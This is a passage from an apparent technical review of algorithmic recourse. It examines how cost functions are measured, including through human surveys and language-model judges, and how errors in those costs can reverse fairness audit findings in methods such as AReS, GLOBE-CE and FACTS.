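Comments about willingness were much closer to what researchers mean by cost. One participant said they would increase their working hours "in a heartbeat", and another was happy to wait a little to build up length of service. People who rated long plans low complained about the time, the money or the number of items. One did not want to change so many things just to apply for a loan.

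Even so, a person's willingness to follow a plan doesn't measure the effort it takes. The plans to work longer and to wait both had an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.20, and the two participants rated them 7 and 6. But working two more hours a day adds about 480 hours of work over a year of 240 working days, while waiting adds none. The person who welcomed longer hours may have wanted the overtime pay.

The curve can also be level where long plans take different amounts of effort. Suppose a participant would work at most 100 hours to get the loan. They would accept a plan that takes 20 hours and reject plans that take 500 and 5,000 hours. Once a plan exceeds their limit, adding more work doesn't lower their willingness any further.

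For a lender choosing which plan to recommend, the result partly supports the usual practice of picking the shortest, because people were most willing to carry out the shortest plans. Tominaga and colleagues suggest adding a firm upper limit on distance. The result gives less support to researchers who rank methods by average distance. If two methods both produce plans on the level part of the curve, the one with the shorter average distance is not clearly better at getting people to act.

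The curves relate willingness only to total distance, so they do not show which features should get more weight. Differences between participants also mattered in every analysis, which is consistent with Choudhury and colleagues' finding that weights fitted to each person predicted that person's choices well. Nobody in the car loan study carried out a plan. Measuring effort directly would mean following refused applicants for months and recording the hours and money they spent.

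### A benchmark with language models as judges

Surveys of this kind are slow and expensive, so language models are an appealing alternative. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (May 2026) proposes four metrics to check whether popular cost functions meet the minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. It also extends existing methods by replacing human labellers with language models, using prompts that describe what a cost should be like. Methods based on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only when language models supplied many more labels. The paper recommends this combination in practice.

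Minimal requirements can rule out bad cost functions but, like the two conditions that Ustun and colleagues set, they don't determine which of two changes takes more effort. Also, if the requirements in the prompts overlap with those behind the metrics, labels from language models will have an advantage on those metrics that is unrelated to real applicants.

Bradley-Terry methods would benefit from more labels because they reduce random error in the fitted scores. If people judge income harder to change than savings 73% of the time, the gap between the two difficulty scores is 1. With ten comparisons, the typical random error in the fitted gap is about 0.7, so an estimate of 0.3 or 1.7 would be unsurprising. With 1,000 comparisons, the typical error is about 0.07.

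Collecting more labels does not correct a judge's consistent errors. If a language model rates income as harder to change than savings only 60% of the time, the fitted gap will settle at 0.4 however many answers it gives. With many answers, the random error would be small, making the estimate look far more reliable than it is.

Another problem with repeated answers from a single language model is that a Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistent the answers are, and consistency depends partly on the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random they are. For one-word answers, halving the temperature doubles the log odds and therefore every gap between scores.

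Such a change of scale can reverse a recommendation even when the costs are Bradley-Terry strengths, $e^{\beta}$, as it can when experts differ in how careful they are. The scores in this example are invented.

| Temperature | Scores for cards, savings and income | Cost of changing cards and savings | Cost of changing income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.8, 1.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

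Changing income has a lower cost than changing both cards and savings at the higher temperature, but a higher cost at the lower temperature. The language model's judgements and its ranking of the features are the same in both rows. A researcher who relies on such labels therefore needs some human judgements to set the scale, even if the language model gets the direction of every comparison right.

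### How well language models predict people's ratings

The case for using language models as judges depends on how closely their answers match people's. Domnich and colleagues tested this with 30 counterfactual scenarios, which 206 people rated on eight qualities, including feasibility (whether the suggested actions were practical and realistic). The scenarios' average feasibility ratings ranged from 1.34 to 5.11 on a scale from 1 to 6.

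They then had versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4 predict the ratings. Accuracy across the eight qualities reached 63% without training on the ratings, and 85% after fine-tuning (further training on examples) when the models only had to choose among three classes of rating.

The result is promising, but some of the scenarios were easy to judge. Domnich and colleagues wanted plans that varied widely in feasibility, so they wrote some that changed a person's age or lowered their education, and compared pay rises of €1,000 and €10,000. Recognising that nobody can get younger is much easier than judging whether closing three credit cards is harder than saving £3,000.

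The human ratings also mix several qualities together. Almost all of the eight qualities correlated with one another, and Domnich and colleagues think people probably judged each scenario as a whole. If so, people may have rated a plan as less feasible partly because they doubted it would work. A language model trained to predict these ratings would learn that mixture rather than effort alone.

### Fourteen models and a loan

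In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran an adapted version of the car loan study on 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Nine were commercial models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, and five had weights that anyone can download. The original materials were unavailable, so they built a new task from the German credit data. They gave each model an applicant's profile and a plan, and asked it to imagine being that applicant and answer the same two questions on the same seven-point scale.

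| | Tominaga and colleagues | Kenny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the ratings | 362 workers in Japan | 14 language models |
| Whose profiles | The participants' own | 39 refused applicants in the data |
| Number of plans | Five per participant | 200 in total |
| Features that could change | 16, mostly about work, education and housing | Loan amount, loan duration, number of existing loans, current account status, savings |
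| Scaling of numerical changes in $\ell_1$ | Range | Standard deviation |

In all 14 models, plans with a lower $\ell_1$ cost tended to get higher willingness ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.51. It ranged from 0.15 for o4-mini to 0.76 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The correlation for o4-mini is very weak, and its margin of error extended almost to zero.

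The direction agrees with the human result for small changes, but the correlation can't show whether the models reproduced the level part of the human curve. Suppose seven plans have distances from 1 to 7. Ratings of 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a correlation of 1. Ratings of 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, which resemble the human pattern, still give 0.80. A correlation of 0.76 could therefore come from a curve like the human one or from a steady decline with some random variation.

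A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a model rates more like a person, either. A program that calculated the $\ell_1$ distance and turned it into a rating would get a perfect correlation, although Tominaga and colleagues found that people don't behave like that. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* compares the models' rankings with human rankings in the other four tasks, but in the loan task it compares their ratings only with the distance, which it acknowledges is not the same as agreement with people. Its overall score still averages the loan correlation with the other four, so a model scores better if it follows the distance more closely.

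The models also had an easier set of changes to judge. All the plans consisted of changes such as a smaller loan, a shorter loan or more savings, so none required a promotion or a degree. The researchers also decided after the fact to leave $\ell_0$ out of the main results. They explain that under $\ell_0$ borrowing one Deutsche Mark less counts as much as borrowing 1,000 less, whereas the car loan study had recorded many quantities in broad steps.

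Every model also rated the plans as explanations, but Kenny and colleagues did not analyse how those ratings varied with distance, so the most surprising human result remains untested in the models. They did use GPT-6 Astra to look for the participants' reasons in 420 of the models' responses, 30 from each model. In ten of the 14 models, responses that described a change as readily feasible clearly tended to have higher willingness ratings. In 11, responses that described the effort as disproportionate clearly tended to have lower ones. The participants' suspicion of very small changes was less common. Twelve models showed some sign of it in their explanation ratings, but it was clear in only four.

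These patterns show that the models' reasons are consistent with their ratings, but the ratings could still be wrong. A model that treats a hard change as easy will both describe it as easy and give it a high rating.

### Common opinion and one applicant's burden

Language models are trained on a great deal of what people write about work, money and debt, so they may be able to predict what most people find hard. Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

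A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by knowing the majority view, so higher agreement doesn't by itself show that the model understands people better than they understand each other. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two lives. Two people picked at random will agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A model that always picks the first life will agree with a random person 70% of the time, even if it knows nothing about that person, but it will be wrong about everyone in the other 30%.

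In recourse, a cost function may matter most for people in the minority. If most applicants could work longer hours fairly easily, a model that follows common opinion will assign longer hours a low cost, even for a single parent with no childcare. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, a shared set of weights also predicted most participants' choices poorly.

Asking the language model many times does not help. Kenny and colleagues explain this by splitting the variation in people's ratings into two parts. With $y$ for a rating and $h$ for the person who gives it,

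$$\text{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\text{Var}(y \mid h)\big] + \text{Var}_h\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid h]\big)$$

The first part is how much one person's answers vary from one occasion to the next, and the second is how much people differ from one another. Suppose half of all applicants are like Ana, who would always rate her willingness to seek a pay rise as 2, and half are like Ben, who has been offered a promotion and would always rate his as 6. The variance is 4, all of it from differences between people. A language model that answered 2 or 6 at random would produce the same average and variance, but its answers would not distinguish applicants like Ana from applicants like Ben.

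For averages, the requirement is much less strict. Kenny and colleagues show that a model with average ratings $\mu_M$ is certain to put two options in the same order as people, whose averages are $\mu_H$, if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_H(i) - \mu_H(j)|, \qquad \epsilon_i = \mu_M(i) - \mu_H(i)$$

Suppose people's average willingness is 5.0 for a smaller loan and 3.5 for a pay rise. A model that rates both a point too high still gets the order right. A model that is accurate about the loan but rates the pay rise two points too high, at 5.5, gets it wrong. The order is easiest to get right when people see a big difference between the two options. In the other four tasks, the models tended to reproduce large differences between human averages more reliably than small ones. They are therefore likely to be less dependable on close comparisons, where a cost function has the most influence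 on which plan a person receives, than on comparisons that any loan officer could settle.

Common opinion is still better than some costs now in use, such as the random numbers in the AReS experiments. A method like PEAR could also start from a language model's answers and then correct them by asking the applicant.

A language model can better tailor its cost estimates to a particular applicant if it has more information about them. If the prompt included the fact that Ben's manager has offered him a promotion, the model would presumably give his pay rise a low cost. But the lender would have to get that fact from Ben, and it could just as well ask him how hard the pay rise would be.

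## How wrong costs change findings of bias: the AReS and GLOBE-CE audits

An auditor who compares thousands of refused people cannot ask each of them how hard it would be to get a pay rise, so the result depends on the auditor's cost function. Such comparisons are still common. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, lists equal recourse cost among the field's fairness measures. The papers that introduced AReS and GLOBE-CE each report a test of whether people could use the method to find a bias that the researchers had built into a model.

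### The AReS study

Rawal and Lakkaraju wrote a model for bail decisions by hand as a short list of rules. Defendants who were not Caucasian had to change twice as many features as Caucasian defendants to get a favourable decision. For example, where a Caucasian defendant only had to get a job, others had to get a job and property.

The researchers then showed 21 people a summary of the recourse available to each racial group. Some saw the rules AReS produced, and the others saw averages of individual plans from AR-LIME, a version of Ustun and colleagues' method that fits a linear model around each person. Participants said whether the model was biased against a racial group and, if so, described the bias. Two evaluators marked each description, and the researchers dropped one response the evaluators disagreed on. In a follow-up, the researchers introduced racial biases into a neural network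 and a logistic regression by trial and error, then asked 36 more people to judge these models.

| Model | Summary shown | Detected a bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | AReS | 90% | 70% |
| Hand-written rules | AR-LIME averages | 20% | 0% |
| Neural network | AReS | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Neural network | AR-LIME averages | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | AReS | 88.9% | 66.7% |
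| Logistic regression | AR-LIME averages | 88.9% | 44.4% |

The first model suited AReS because it was a list of rules in the format AReS produces, and AReS recovered it exactly. The AR-LIME averages were a weak baseline, since Rawal and Lakkaraju found that averaging led to incorrect and misleading summaries. The follow-up is a fairer test, but its percentages are consistent with groups of only nine people, in which one person's answer would change a figure by 11 points.

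### The GLOBE-CE study

Ley and colleagues recruited 24 people with a background in machine learning and split them equally between AReS and GLOBE-CE. Seven failed a question that checked whether they understood the concepts. The researchers then analysed the answers of eight people from each group.

| Model | Method | Said there was a bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | AReS | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
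| First | GLOBE-CE | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Second | AReS | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Second | GLOBE-CE | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The first model was a decision tree with the following rules for refused people.

| Group | What they need | Unit cost | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Job and property | 2 | 90% |
| Men | Healthcare | 1 | 10% |
| Women | Job, property and savings | 3 | 10% |
| Women | Healthcare | 1 | 90% |

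The first rule for women is stricter than the one for men, but few refused women need it. Most of them already have a job, property and savings, and lack only healthcare. Ley and colleagues therefore describe the recourse as biased against men.

Everyone in the study saw the same rules for this model, but only the GLOBE-CE group saw the costs and shares. Seven people in that group answered correctly, and nobody in the AReS group did. This difference shows that people need to know how many applicants each rule affects, but it doesn't show which method searches better. Without the shares, the AReS group presumably compared three changes with two and concluded that women were worse off.

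The second model was a support vector machine, which separates accepted from refused profiles with as wide a margin as possible. Ley and colleagues added an invented group of foreign workers to the HELOC data and made recourse more costly for them. The quality of the search mattered this time, because GLOBE-CE's costs were close to the lowest possible, while AReS's higher costs were misleading. However, with eight people in each group, a split as uneven as four correct descriptions against none would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

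### What counted as the correct answer

Both studies counted a participant's answer as right if it agreed with the researchers' own cost function. Rawal and Lakkaraju defined the bias in their hand-written model by the number of features and set every feature's cost to 1 instead of using Bradley-Terry scores. Ley and colleagues used unit costs for their first model and straight-line distance for their second.

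The studies therefore test whether people can read a summary of recourse. They cannot show that the group with the higher cost would have more work to do, which is easy to doubt for Ley and colleagues' first model.

### Repricing the first GLOBE-CE model

With unit costs, the average cost for refused men is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, and for refused women it is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so men appear worse off by 0.7.

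Now let $j$, $p$, $s$ and $h$ be the true costs of getting a job, property, savings and healthcare. The gap between men and women becomes

$$0.9\,(j + p) + 0.1\,h - 0.1\,(j + p + s) - 0.9\,h = 0.8\,(j + p) - 0.1\,s - 0.8\,h$$

For most refused people, the comparison is between healthcare for women and a job plus property for men. The finding therefore reverses if healthcare is harder to get than a job and property together. The exact threshold is slightly lower because a few women also need savings. If the other three costs are 1, it is 1.875 rather than 2. With healthcare at 3 and everything else at 1, the average cost is 2.1 for men and 3.0 for women, so women are worse off by 0.9.

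Ley and colleagues don't say what getting healthcare involves in their example, and you can't tell from the model or the data. If it means signing a form, they have the direction right. But if it means getting health insurance and a woman's employer doesn't offer it, she may have to find a job that offers it or pay for a policy herself for years.

### When new weights can reverse a finding

The same calculation works for any audit in which each person's plan is fixed. Let $w_i$ be the weight of feature $i$, and let $\bar a_i$ be the average change in that feature across a group's refused people, counting zero for those who don't change it. Then

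$$\text{gap} = \sum_i w_i\, d_i, \qquad d_i = \bar a_i^{\,A} - \bar a_i^{\,B}$$

For the first GLOBE-CE model, with men as group A, the differences are as follows.

| Feature | Average change, men | Average change, women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Property | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Savings | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Healthcare | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

If some differences are positive and others negative, an auditor can choose positive weights that make either group look worse off, by putting enough weight on a feature that group changes more. The gap keeps the same sign under all positive weights only if one group changes every feature at least as much as the other does.

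An auditor can also work out how wrong the weights would have to be to overturn the finding that men are worse off. In the table, the positive differences add up to 1.6 and the negative ones to −0.9. Suppose each true weight could differ from the weight used by a factor of up to $k$. In the worst case for the finding, the gap is $1.6/k - 0.9k$, which is positive only while $k$ is below about 1.33. The finding could therefore fail if the weights are wrong by a third, and few people would claim to know the relative difficulty of getting a job and getting healthcare that precisely.

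Wrong costs may be much less likely to change the finding of bias in the hand-written AReS model. In each of its two pairs of rules, defendants who aren't Caucasian have to do everything that Caucasian defendants do, plus one more thing. If the same share of each group needs each kind of plan, no positive weights can reverse the finding. But suppose most refused Caucasians had to give up drugs, under the pair that also requires the others to pay rent, while most of the others came under the other pair and had to get a job and property. The finding would then depend on whether giving up drugs is harder than getting both a job and property.

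The test assumes that people keep the same plan when the weights change. Suppose a man could raise either his income by two bins or his savings by three, while a woman's only option is to raise her income by one bin. If both weights are 1, he chooses the income plan at a cost of 2, and her cost is 1. Since both plans raise only income and hers raises it less, her cost seems to be lower whatever the weights. But if the weight on income rises to 10, he switches to savings at a cost of 3, while her cost is 10. An auditor who changes the weights therefore has to search for each person's lowest-cost plan again.

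In one common case, a finding of bias is less likely to be affected by wrong cost weights if people can switch plans. If the model is linear, everyone can change every feature without limit, and costs grow in proportion to the change, then the same mix of features is best for everyone. At Ana's lender, each missing point costs 0.01 through income. If new weights made savings the best route, the cost per point would change by the same factor for every applicant, so the group with the larger average shortfall would have the higher average cost under any weights. This no longer holds once some people reach a limit, such as having no more credit cards to close, or cannot change a feature at all.

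### Four kinds of error

Changing the costs in the GLOBE-CE example separates four errors that an audit can make.

| Change to the audit | Average cost, men | Average cost, women | Who looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every change costs 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | Men |
| Every change costs 2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | Men |
| Healthcare costs 3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | Women |
| Healthcare costs 2 for women and 1 for men | 1.9 | 2.1 | Women |
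| Search misses the plan for a job and property | 1.0 | 1.2 | Women |

An error in the common scale is the least serious because it cannot change the sign of the gap. It matters only if the auditor has a fixed limit. With a limit of 1 point, a gap of 0.7 would pass, but doubling every cost would raise it to 1.4 and it would fail. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) avoids this problem by dividing one group's average cost by the other's, which gives 1.58 at either scale.

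Wrong feature weights can reverse the finding, as the healthcare example shows. Bradley-Terry scores add another risk because the experts' answers determine only the differences between scores. If the scores are 3 for healthcare and 1 for everything else, women are worse off by 0.9 on average. Scores of 5 and 3 fit the answers equally well, but they give averages of 5.9 for men and 5.4 for women, so men appear worse off. Adding 2 to every score raises the men's average more because refused men change 1.9 features on average and refused women change 1.2.

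If costs differ by group, a shared cost function can hide a bias, because identical plans may take one group more effort. It can also show a bias that doesn't exist, if the group with the longer plans finds each change easier. Weights that are exactly right for the average person don't correct this error. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that equal distances may not be enough for fairness when groups differ in their ability to act.

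Their simulations also show how a measure can miss this. People competed for 100 places in each of 20 rounds, and those who lost could improve and try again. The disadvantaged group started with lower scores. When both groups improved at the same rate, its successful members made 1.21 times as much total change as those of the other group and waited 0.65 rounds longer. When the disadvantaged group improved only half as fast, the ratio fell to 1.11, although the extra wait rose to 1.84 rounds. Bell and colleagues call the amount of improvement "effort", so a person who works just as hard but improves half as fast counts as making half the effort. The gap in effort therefore appears to shrink when the disadvantaged group improves more slowly.

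The last kind of error comes from the search, which may miss the lowest-cost plans or find no plan at all for many people. In the table, a search that misses the plan for a job and property covers only a tenth of refused men. Since those men need only healthcare, the average for men falls to 1.0 and women appear worse off. An unnecessary change in the women's healthcare plans would also make women appear worse off, by raising their average from 1.2 to 2.1.

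Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that errors in AReS could hide real biases, especially against small groups, or lead it to report biases that don't exist. They recommend running AReS several times with different settings and investigating further before acting on a result. Ley and colleagues recommend testing the same set of random directions on both groups, so that one group doesn't get a better plan by luck. GLOBE-CE's single direction could still disadvantage a group whose members have varied needs, because fewer of them would find their best plan in that direction.

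Raimondi and colleagues account for people left without a plan by also reporting the difference between the shares of each group that have one. This difference was zero in their experiments because everyone had a plan. They also gave every feature the same weight. Their algorithm's decision rule is flawed because it accepts any cost ratio below a threshold, so it counts a very low ratio as equality even though the other group has far higher costs.

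### Training a model to close the gap

An error in an audit may lead only to a wrong report. It does more damage if a lender changes the model to close the measured gap. Gupta and colleagues developed a way to do this during training. For a support vector machine with coefficients $w$, their method amounts to minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda \left|\, \bar r_A - \bar r_B \right| + \nu \sum_i \epsilon_i$$

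The first term favours a wide margin, the second penalises the difference between the groups' average distances to the boundary, and the third penalises errors on the training data. Changing the model changes which people it refuses, so the program uses the decisions from each round to calculate the averages for the next.

They tested the method on four datasets, comparing groups by sex, age or marital status. With linear models, the gap fell by 52–90% on the training data but by only 0–29% on the test data. With curved (polynomial) boundaries, it fell by 51–100% in training and 23–55% in testing. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. A second method, for models whose formula is unknown, gives less weight in training to refused people who are far from the boundary, which tends to move the boundary towards them. It reduced the gap on test data by 14–100% and lowered accuracy by up to about 7%.

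Gupta and colleagues set the cost of every feature to 1 in the support vector machine experiments. Their formula allows other costs, but it multiplies the applicant's features by those costs and then scores the result with the original model. Suppose a model has one feature and accepts anyone with a value of at least 10, and the cost factor is 2. An applicant who already has 10 would get a distance of 20 − 10 = 10, even though the model already accepts them. The formula needs correcting before anyone uses it with unequal costs.

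When the costs are wrong, closing the measured gap can widen the true one. Suppose the lender in the GLOBE-CE example waives the property requirement for 70% of refused men. Under unit costs, the men's average falls from 1.9 to 1.2, the same as the women's. If healthcare actually costs 3, the men's true average falls from 2.1 to 1.4 while the women's stays at 3.0. The waiver widens the true gap from 0.9 to 1.6, but an audit using unit costs would find no bias.

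The average cost can also fall without recourse getting easier for anyone. In the first example of recourse bias, the three refused women had minimum costs of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14, and the men's average was 0.05. If the lender also refuses three more women with minimum costs of 0.01 each, the women's average drops from 0.10 to 0.055 and the gap almost disappears. Making recourse harder for men would close the gap too. The penalty on the difference doesn't distinguish these changes from real improvements, although the penalty on errors may discourage them.

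When Bell and colleagues tried Gupta and colleagues' method in one of their simulations, the boundary slowly turned over several rounds until it was reversed, so people had to make their features worse to be accepted. Bell and colleagues therefore left the method out of their main comparison.

von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, retested the method on artificial data with 50 refused people from each group. They measured the gap in two ways. One was the average distance to the boundary, in units of the model's margin. The other was the average cost of the cheapest action, taking into account how it would affect other features.

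| Features in the data | Training | Accuracy | Distance gap | Causal cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Ordinary | 86.5% | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Independent | Equalised | 68.1% | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Linear causal links | Ordinary | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 |
| Linear causal links | Equalised | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear causal links | Ordinary | 88.2% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Nonlinear causal links | Equalised | 66.3% | 0.25 | 0.21 |

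The loss of accuracy is much larger than Gupta and colleagues found. (With curved boundaries, accuracy stayed above 90%, but on one dataset the distance gap grew from 0.04 to 0.37.)

In the first two rows, the features are independent, so changing one doesn't affect the others. Both measures should then be distances in different units, yet one fell by 96% and the other by 30%. A wider margin is a likely explanation. Halving all the coefficients of a linear model, including its constant, doubles the margin and so halves the gap in margin units, without changing any decision or real distance. Gupta and colleagues' training penalty also uses margin units, so the program can reduce the penalty partly by changing the scale. With 50 people in each group, chance may also have contributed.

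### What causal definitions add

von Kügelgen and colleagues propose two definitions of fair recourse based on a causal model. The group definition compares average costs, as Gupta and colleagues do, but uses the causal cost. The individual definition asks whether a person's cost would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. To answer this, the causal model predicts how the person's other features would have differed, which gives an imagined twin. With $r$ as the minimum causal cost, $v$ as a person and $v_a$ as their twin in group $a$, the measure of unfairness is the largest difference that anyone faces:

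$$\Delta_{\text{ind}} = \max_{v,\,a} \left|\, r(v) - r(v_a) \right|$$

The individual definition leads to a different finding for the first GLOBE-CE model. Suppose sex has no effect on the other features, so each person's twin differs from them only in sex. A woman without a job, property or savings has to change all three, while her male twin would have to change only two. Someone who lacks only healthcare needs the same change either way. So nobody would have a lower cost as a woman, and some people would have a higher one. Unlike the group comparison, this result holds under any positive weights that are the same for both sexes. A participant who said the model was biased against women was therefore right under the individual definition, although wrong by Ley and colleagues' standard.

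On real data, causal costs can change which groups appear furthest apart. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared eight groups in the Adult data, defined by sex, age and nationality, using ten refused people from each. The largest gap was between older American men and older non-American women when measured by distance, but between older American women and older non-American women when measured by causal cost.

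However, the causal model does not determine the feature weights. The largest individual gap was for an older woman who wasn't American and worked 25 hours a week. Her lowest-cost plan was to work 92 hours, at a cost of 67.0, while her American male twin's was to finish professional school, at a cost of 5.5. Her cost is the number of extra hours, so finishing professional school counted the same as working 5.5 more hours a week. If education had counted 12 times as much, the twin's plan would have cost 66 and the gap would almost have disappeared, unless he had a lower-cost alternative. Neither plan's cost is a sensible measure of effort, since hardly anyone can work 92 hours a week.

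von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that a model is individually fair if it uses only features that the protected characteristic doesn't affect. This requires that the available actions, and their costs, don't depend on the group either. They note that this may fail if law or custom keeps a group out of certain jobs, or discourages its members from applying for a qualification. The proof therefore rules out the very error that shared costs can't detect. In their simulation with independent features, limiting a support vector machine to such features also reduced its accuracy from 86.5% to 65.5%.

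Recourse can also be made more equal without changing the model. In another example, two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one group are twice as spread out. The lender approves everyone above the average, so approval rates are equal, but refused people in the more varied group are on average twice as far from approval. Only a model that approves everyone or refuses everyone would make recourse perfectly equal. von Kügelgen and colleagues instead consider a subsidy of 1.5 units for everyone in the more varied group who is more than 1.5 units below the threshold. Nobody's decision changes, but the gap in average distance falls from about 0.8 to 0.1.

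The subsidy reduces the gap in income that people still have to make up. If members of one group also find it harder to get a pay rise of a given size, a lender would need to know how much harder before it could set a subsidy that makes the effort equal.

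## Fairness audits that depend less on costs: FACTS

An auditor who does not trust any cost function can instead check whether the same changes work equally often for both groups. Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) based an audit method called FACTS on this comparison in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*.

They also object to averages. In their opening example, a model refuses to promote ten employees, five from each of two races. The average cost of recourse is 2.0 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, so the second looks worse off, but only because one person in it has a cost of 6. If nobody can realistically manage a cost above 2, promotion is within reach for 80% of the second group and 60% of the first, so the first looks worse off.

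### How FACTS compares groups

FACTS first looks for subgroups of refused people. In an audit by sex, it collects descriptions, such as "aged 41 to 50 and works in sales", that fit at least 1% of refused men and at least 1% of refused women. For its candidate plans ("actions" in the paper), it collects combinations of values that at least 1% of accepted people share. For each subgroup, it keeps the plans that change only features named in the subgroup's description.

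FACTS then applies every plan to every man and woman in the subgroup, runs the model on the changed profiles and records how many refusals each plan reverses. Everyone in the subgroup starts with the same values for the features that change, so a cost function based on features gives each plan the same cost for all of them. Any error in that cost is therefore the same for men and women.

### Six definitions of fairness

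Let $\text{eff}(a, G)$ be the share of group $G$ for whom plan $a$ reverses the refusal. Kavouras and colleagues measure the effectiveness $E$ of a list of plans $A$ in two ways. In the micro view, people choose for themselves, so $E$ is the share of the group for whom at least one plan works. In the macro view, an outside body such as an employer applies one plan to the whole group, so $E$ is the success rate of the best plan, $\max_{a \in A} \text{eff}(a, G)$.

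Two definitions need no costs. Equal effectiveness requires the list to work for the same share of both groups, and equal choice for recourse requires both groups to have the same number of plans that work for at least a share $\phi$ of their members:

$$E(A, G_0) = E(A, G_1), \qquad \left|\{a : \text{eff}(a, G_0) \ge \phi\}\right| = \left|\{a : \text{eff}(a, G_1) \ge \phi\}\right|$$

A third needs a budget $c$. Equal effectiveness within budget makes the first comparison again using only $A_c$, the plans that cost at most $c$:

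$$E(A_c, G_0) = E(A_c, G_1)$$

The other three use a cost function. Equal cost of effectiveness requires both groups to need the same budget to reach a success rate of $\phi$. The fair effectiveness-cost trade-off requires equal success at every budget. Equal conditional mean recourse compares average minimum costs, $\bar r^*$, among people who have a plan that works:

$$\min\{c : E(A_c, G_0) \ge \phi\} = \min\{c : E(A_c, G_1) \ge \phi\}$$

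$$\max_c \left|E(A_c, G_0) - E(A_c, G_1)\right| = 0, \qquad \bar r^*(A, G_0) = \bar r^*(A, G_1)$$

The largest gap in the trade-off depends only on the order of the plans' costs, because raising the budget adds plans one after another. An auditor who could rank the plans correctly by cost would not need to know how much harder each is than the one before.

Suppose a lender has refused ten men and ten women who share an income band and have low savings and no guarantor. Finding a guarantor costs 1 and reverses the decision for five of the women. Raising savings by two bins costs 2 and works for all ten men. Raising income by three bins costs 3 and works for the other five women. None of these changes works for anyone else. The average minimum cost is 2 for both sexes, but the fairness definitions give different results.

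| Definition | Men | Women | Who looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness, micro | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Equal effectiveness, macro | 100% | 50% | Women |
| Equal choice, $\phi = 0.3$ | 1 plan | 2 plans | Men |
| Equal choice, $\phi = 0.7$ | 1 plan | 0 plans | Women |
| Within a budget of 1 | 0% | 50% | Men |
| Within a budget of 2 | 100% | 50% | Women |
| Equal cost of effectiveness, macro, $\phi = 0.7$ | 2 | No plan | Women |
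| Equal conditional mean recourse | 2 | 2 | Neither |

The largest gap at any budget is 50 points, so the trade-off is unequal too. The trade-off definition is the only one with a test for whether a gap could be due to chance. With ten people in each group, a gap of up to about 61 points counts as fair at the usual 5% level.

### What FACTS found

Kavouras and colleagues audited logistic regression models on four datasets: Adult (by sex and by race), COMPAS, a set of Chicago police risk scores, and records of an advertising campaign. On Adult, FACTS compared men and women in 12,880 subgroups. The table gives the ranks of three subgroups that each came first under one of the definitions, where rank 1 is the most unfair.

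| Definition | Single white people aged 41–50, not living in a family | Married white clerical workers, full-time in the private sector | Sales workers aged 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | 2,950 (men) | 10,063 (women) | 275 (women) |
| Equal choice, $\phi = 0.7$ | 6 (men) | 1 (women) | Fair |
| Within a budget of 5 | Fair | 2,806 (women) | 70 (women) |
| Within a budget of 10 | 2,350 (men) | 8,518 (women) | 226 (women) |
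| Equal cost of effectiveness, $\phi = 0.3$ | Fair | Fair | 1 (women) |
| Equal cost of effectiveness, $\phi = 0.7$ | 1 (men) | 12 (women) | Fair |
| Equal conditional mean recourse | Fair | 3,145 (women) | Fair |

The group in brackets is the one that looks worse off. Kavouras and colleagues reasonably argue that the definitions capture different kinds of difficulty. For example, an organisation that can afford only one training programme should care about the best single plan, but an applicant choosing for herself should not.

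But some of the movement depends on where the thresholds are set. Among the single people, getting married reversed the decision for 70.49% of women, while no plan reached 70% for men, so the gap in cost counted as infinite. That percentage is consistent with 43 women out of 61. If getting married had worked for one woman fewer, no plan would have reached 70% for either sex, and FACTS would have called the subgroup fair by this definition. First place is also less significant than it sounds, because 301 subgroups tied for it.

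The overall direction of bias also changes with the metric. Among the tenth of subgroups ranked most unfair by equal effectiveness, 1,040 showed bias against women and 39 against men. By conditional mean recourse, the counts were 565 and 540. The conditional mean leaves out everyone without a plan, which probably hides much of the women's disadvantage.

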